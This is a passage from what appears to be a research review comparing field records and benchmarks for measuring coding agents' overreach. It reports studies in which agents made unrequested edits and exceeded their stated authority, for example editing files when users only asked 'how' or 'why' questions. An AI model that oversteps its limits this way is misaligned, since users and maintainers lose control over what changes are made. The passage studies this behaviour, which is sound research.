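Using tests to identify unneeded code found more of it than the models' own checks did, but made more mistakes. This method removed every block that neither the agent's own tests nor the project's existing tests required. It eliminated 67.3 percent of the unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed. About 89 percent of the trimmed patches still passed the hidden tests, compared with 98 percent after the models' own checks.

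This experiment measures excess code without relying on reviewers to notice it, and anyone can repeat it. But it measures excess against the tests rather than the request, so a requested feature that no test covers looks unneeded. Goel and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on true excess. They have prepared 80 blocks for people to label, but nobody has labelled them yet. The study also leaves out patches that failed the tests, where most detectable underreach would be.

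### What each kind of evidence can control

| | Field records | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known request | Often missing, or described by the agent afterwards | Written in advance, though the tests may ask for more or less |
| A human who can object | Present, if someone reads the change | Absent or simulated |
| Later maintenance | Visible for months or years | Absent |
| Repeatability | Each job happens once | Researchers can rerun each task |
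| Freedom from selection | People choose which jobs to delegate | Every agent gets the same tasks, but researchers chose them |

Scope is easier to judge when the request is fixed, but real requests usually change. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) turned recorded sessions into benchmark tasks. In 87.6 percent of the tasks, the requirements depended on something the user had added, clarified or revised after the first message. They combined the user's messages into one complete statement, which makes the task repeatable but no longer tests whether an agent follows changes made during a session.

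*Overeager Coding Agents* measured how stating an agent's limits in the prompt affects overreach. Claude Code never exceeded its authority when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it exceeded it 17.1 percent of the time in matching tasks without that statement. A benchmark with very explicit prompts may therefore underestimate overreach in ordinary use.

Some researchers add a simulated user to the benchmark to supply objections. *SWE-Together* (2026) replays recorded sessions with new agents and counts how often the simulated user has to correct them. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, built a simulator that first infers what the original user wanted so that it can respond to actions the original agent never took. But in 52.2 percent of its replays, the simulator asked at least once for extra work that the real user had never requested, such as another run of the checks.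 An agent that complies is then no longer working to the real user's request. The *SWE-Together* simulator had a different problem in the same test, where it just accepted the agent's work or told it to continue at some point in 96.1 percent of replays.

No benchmark discussed here measures what happens to a patch once it is in use, so Takerngsaksiri and colleagues needed field records to find that merged agent changes require follow-up fixes more often than human ones.

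Repeating a task shows how much the outcome depends on chance. Lu, Zeng and colleagues ran each combination of task and agent setup three times, and 22.8 percent of the combinations succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A field record covers only one run. If an agent would rewrite the logging module in one run out of three, its pull request either contains the rewrite or doesn't, so it can't show that rate.

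The researchers' choice of tasks can still bias the sample. Lu, Zeng and colleagues kept only tasks with 100 to 5,000 changed lines outside tests, and excluded those that only updated documentation or needed outside credentials. A one-line fix that an agent might inflate into a large rewrite would probably not qualify, because the researchers measured the size of the finished change.

### Failures that only one method reveals

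Field records can show an agent ignoring a preference the developer stated mid-session. Single-request benchmarks miss this, which could be an important gap because Baumann and colleagues found that users often push back. Records can also show competent work that conflicts with a project's plans, such as Copilot's rejected change to .NET's regular-expression parser. SWE-bench tasks come from changes that projects accepted, so they rarely test whether an agent leaves code alone when it should.

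Many project rules also depend on things that a controlled run lacks. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of compliance with such rules, lists the pull request, the review thread, the issue tracker and the automated checking service among these missing things. Without a review, a run can't show whether an agent follows a reviewer's instructions.

Controlled tests can reveal extra changes that nobody noticed and results that nobody measured. *Merged, Not Measured* reran 30 performance fixes that maintainers had merged, all of which appear as accepted in the merge records. Nine brought no significant improvement or made performance worse. For 17 of 28 fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't have shown whether the fix worked.

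A controlled test can also count the times an agent could have overreached but didn't. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, continued 100 real coding sessions with a simulated user who asked only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6, although the user had requested no changes. Complaints from live sessions show the same failure, but they don't show how often agents answered such questions without editing anything. The counts include harmless edits to comments and documentation. A language model also simulated the output of the agents' commands, so the rates might differ in real repositories.

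Some newer benchmarks grade scope directly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks. Maintainers can specify which files a patch may change and how large it may be, and a language model can check whether the edits stay within a particular function. A patch that breaks an essential limit scores zero, even if it works. The requests are deliberately short, so agents have to infer some of the boundaries, as they do in the field.

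These limits catch the logging rewrite even if no reviewer complains, but they could also fail a valid solution that needs an unexpected file. To reduce this risk, the maintainers write alternative solutions and check that the grading accepts them. Cognition, which sells Devin, runs the benchmark and doesn't plan to publish the tasks. Keeping them private makes it harder for models to memorise the answers, but it also means outsiders can't check whether the limits match the requests.
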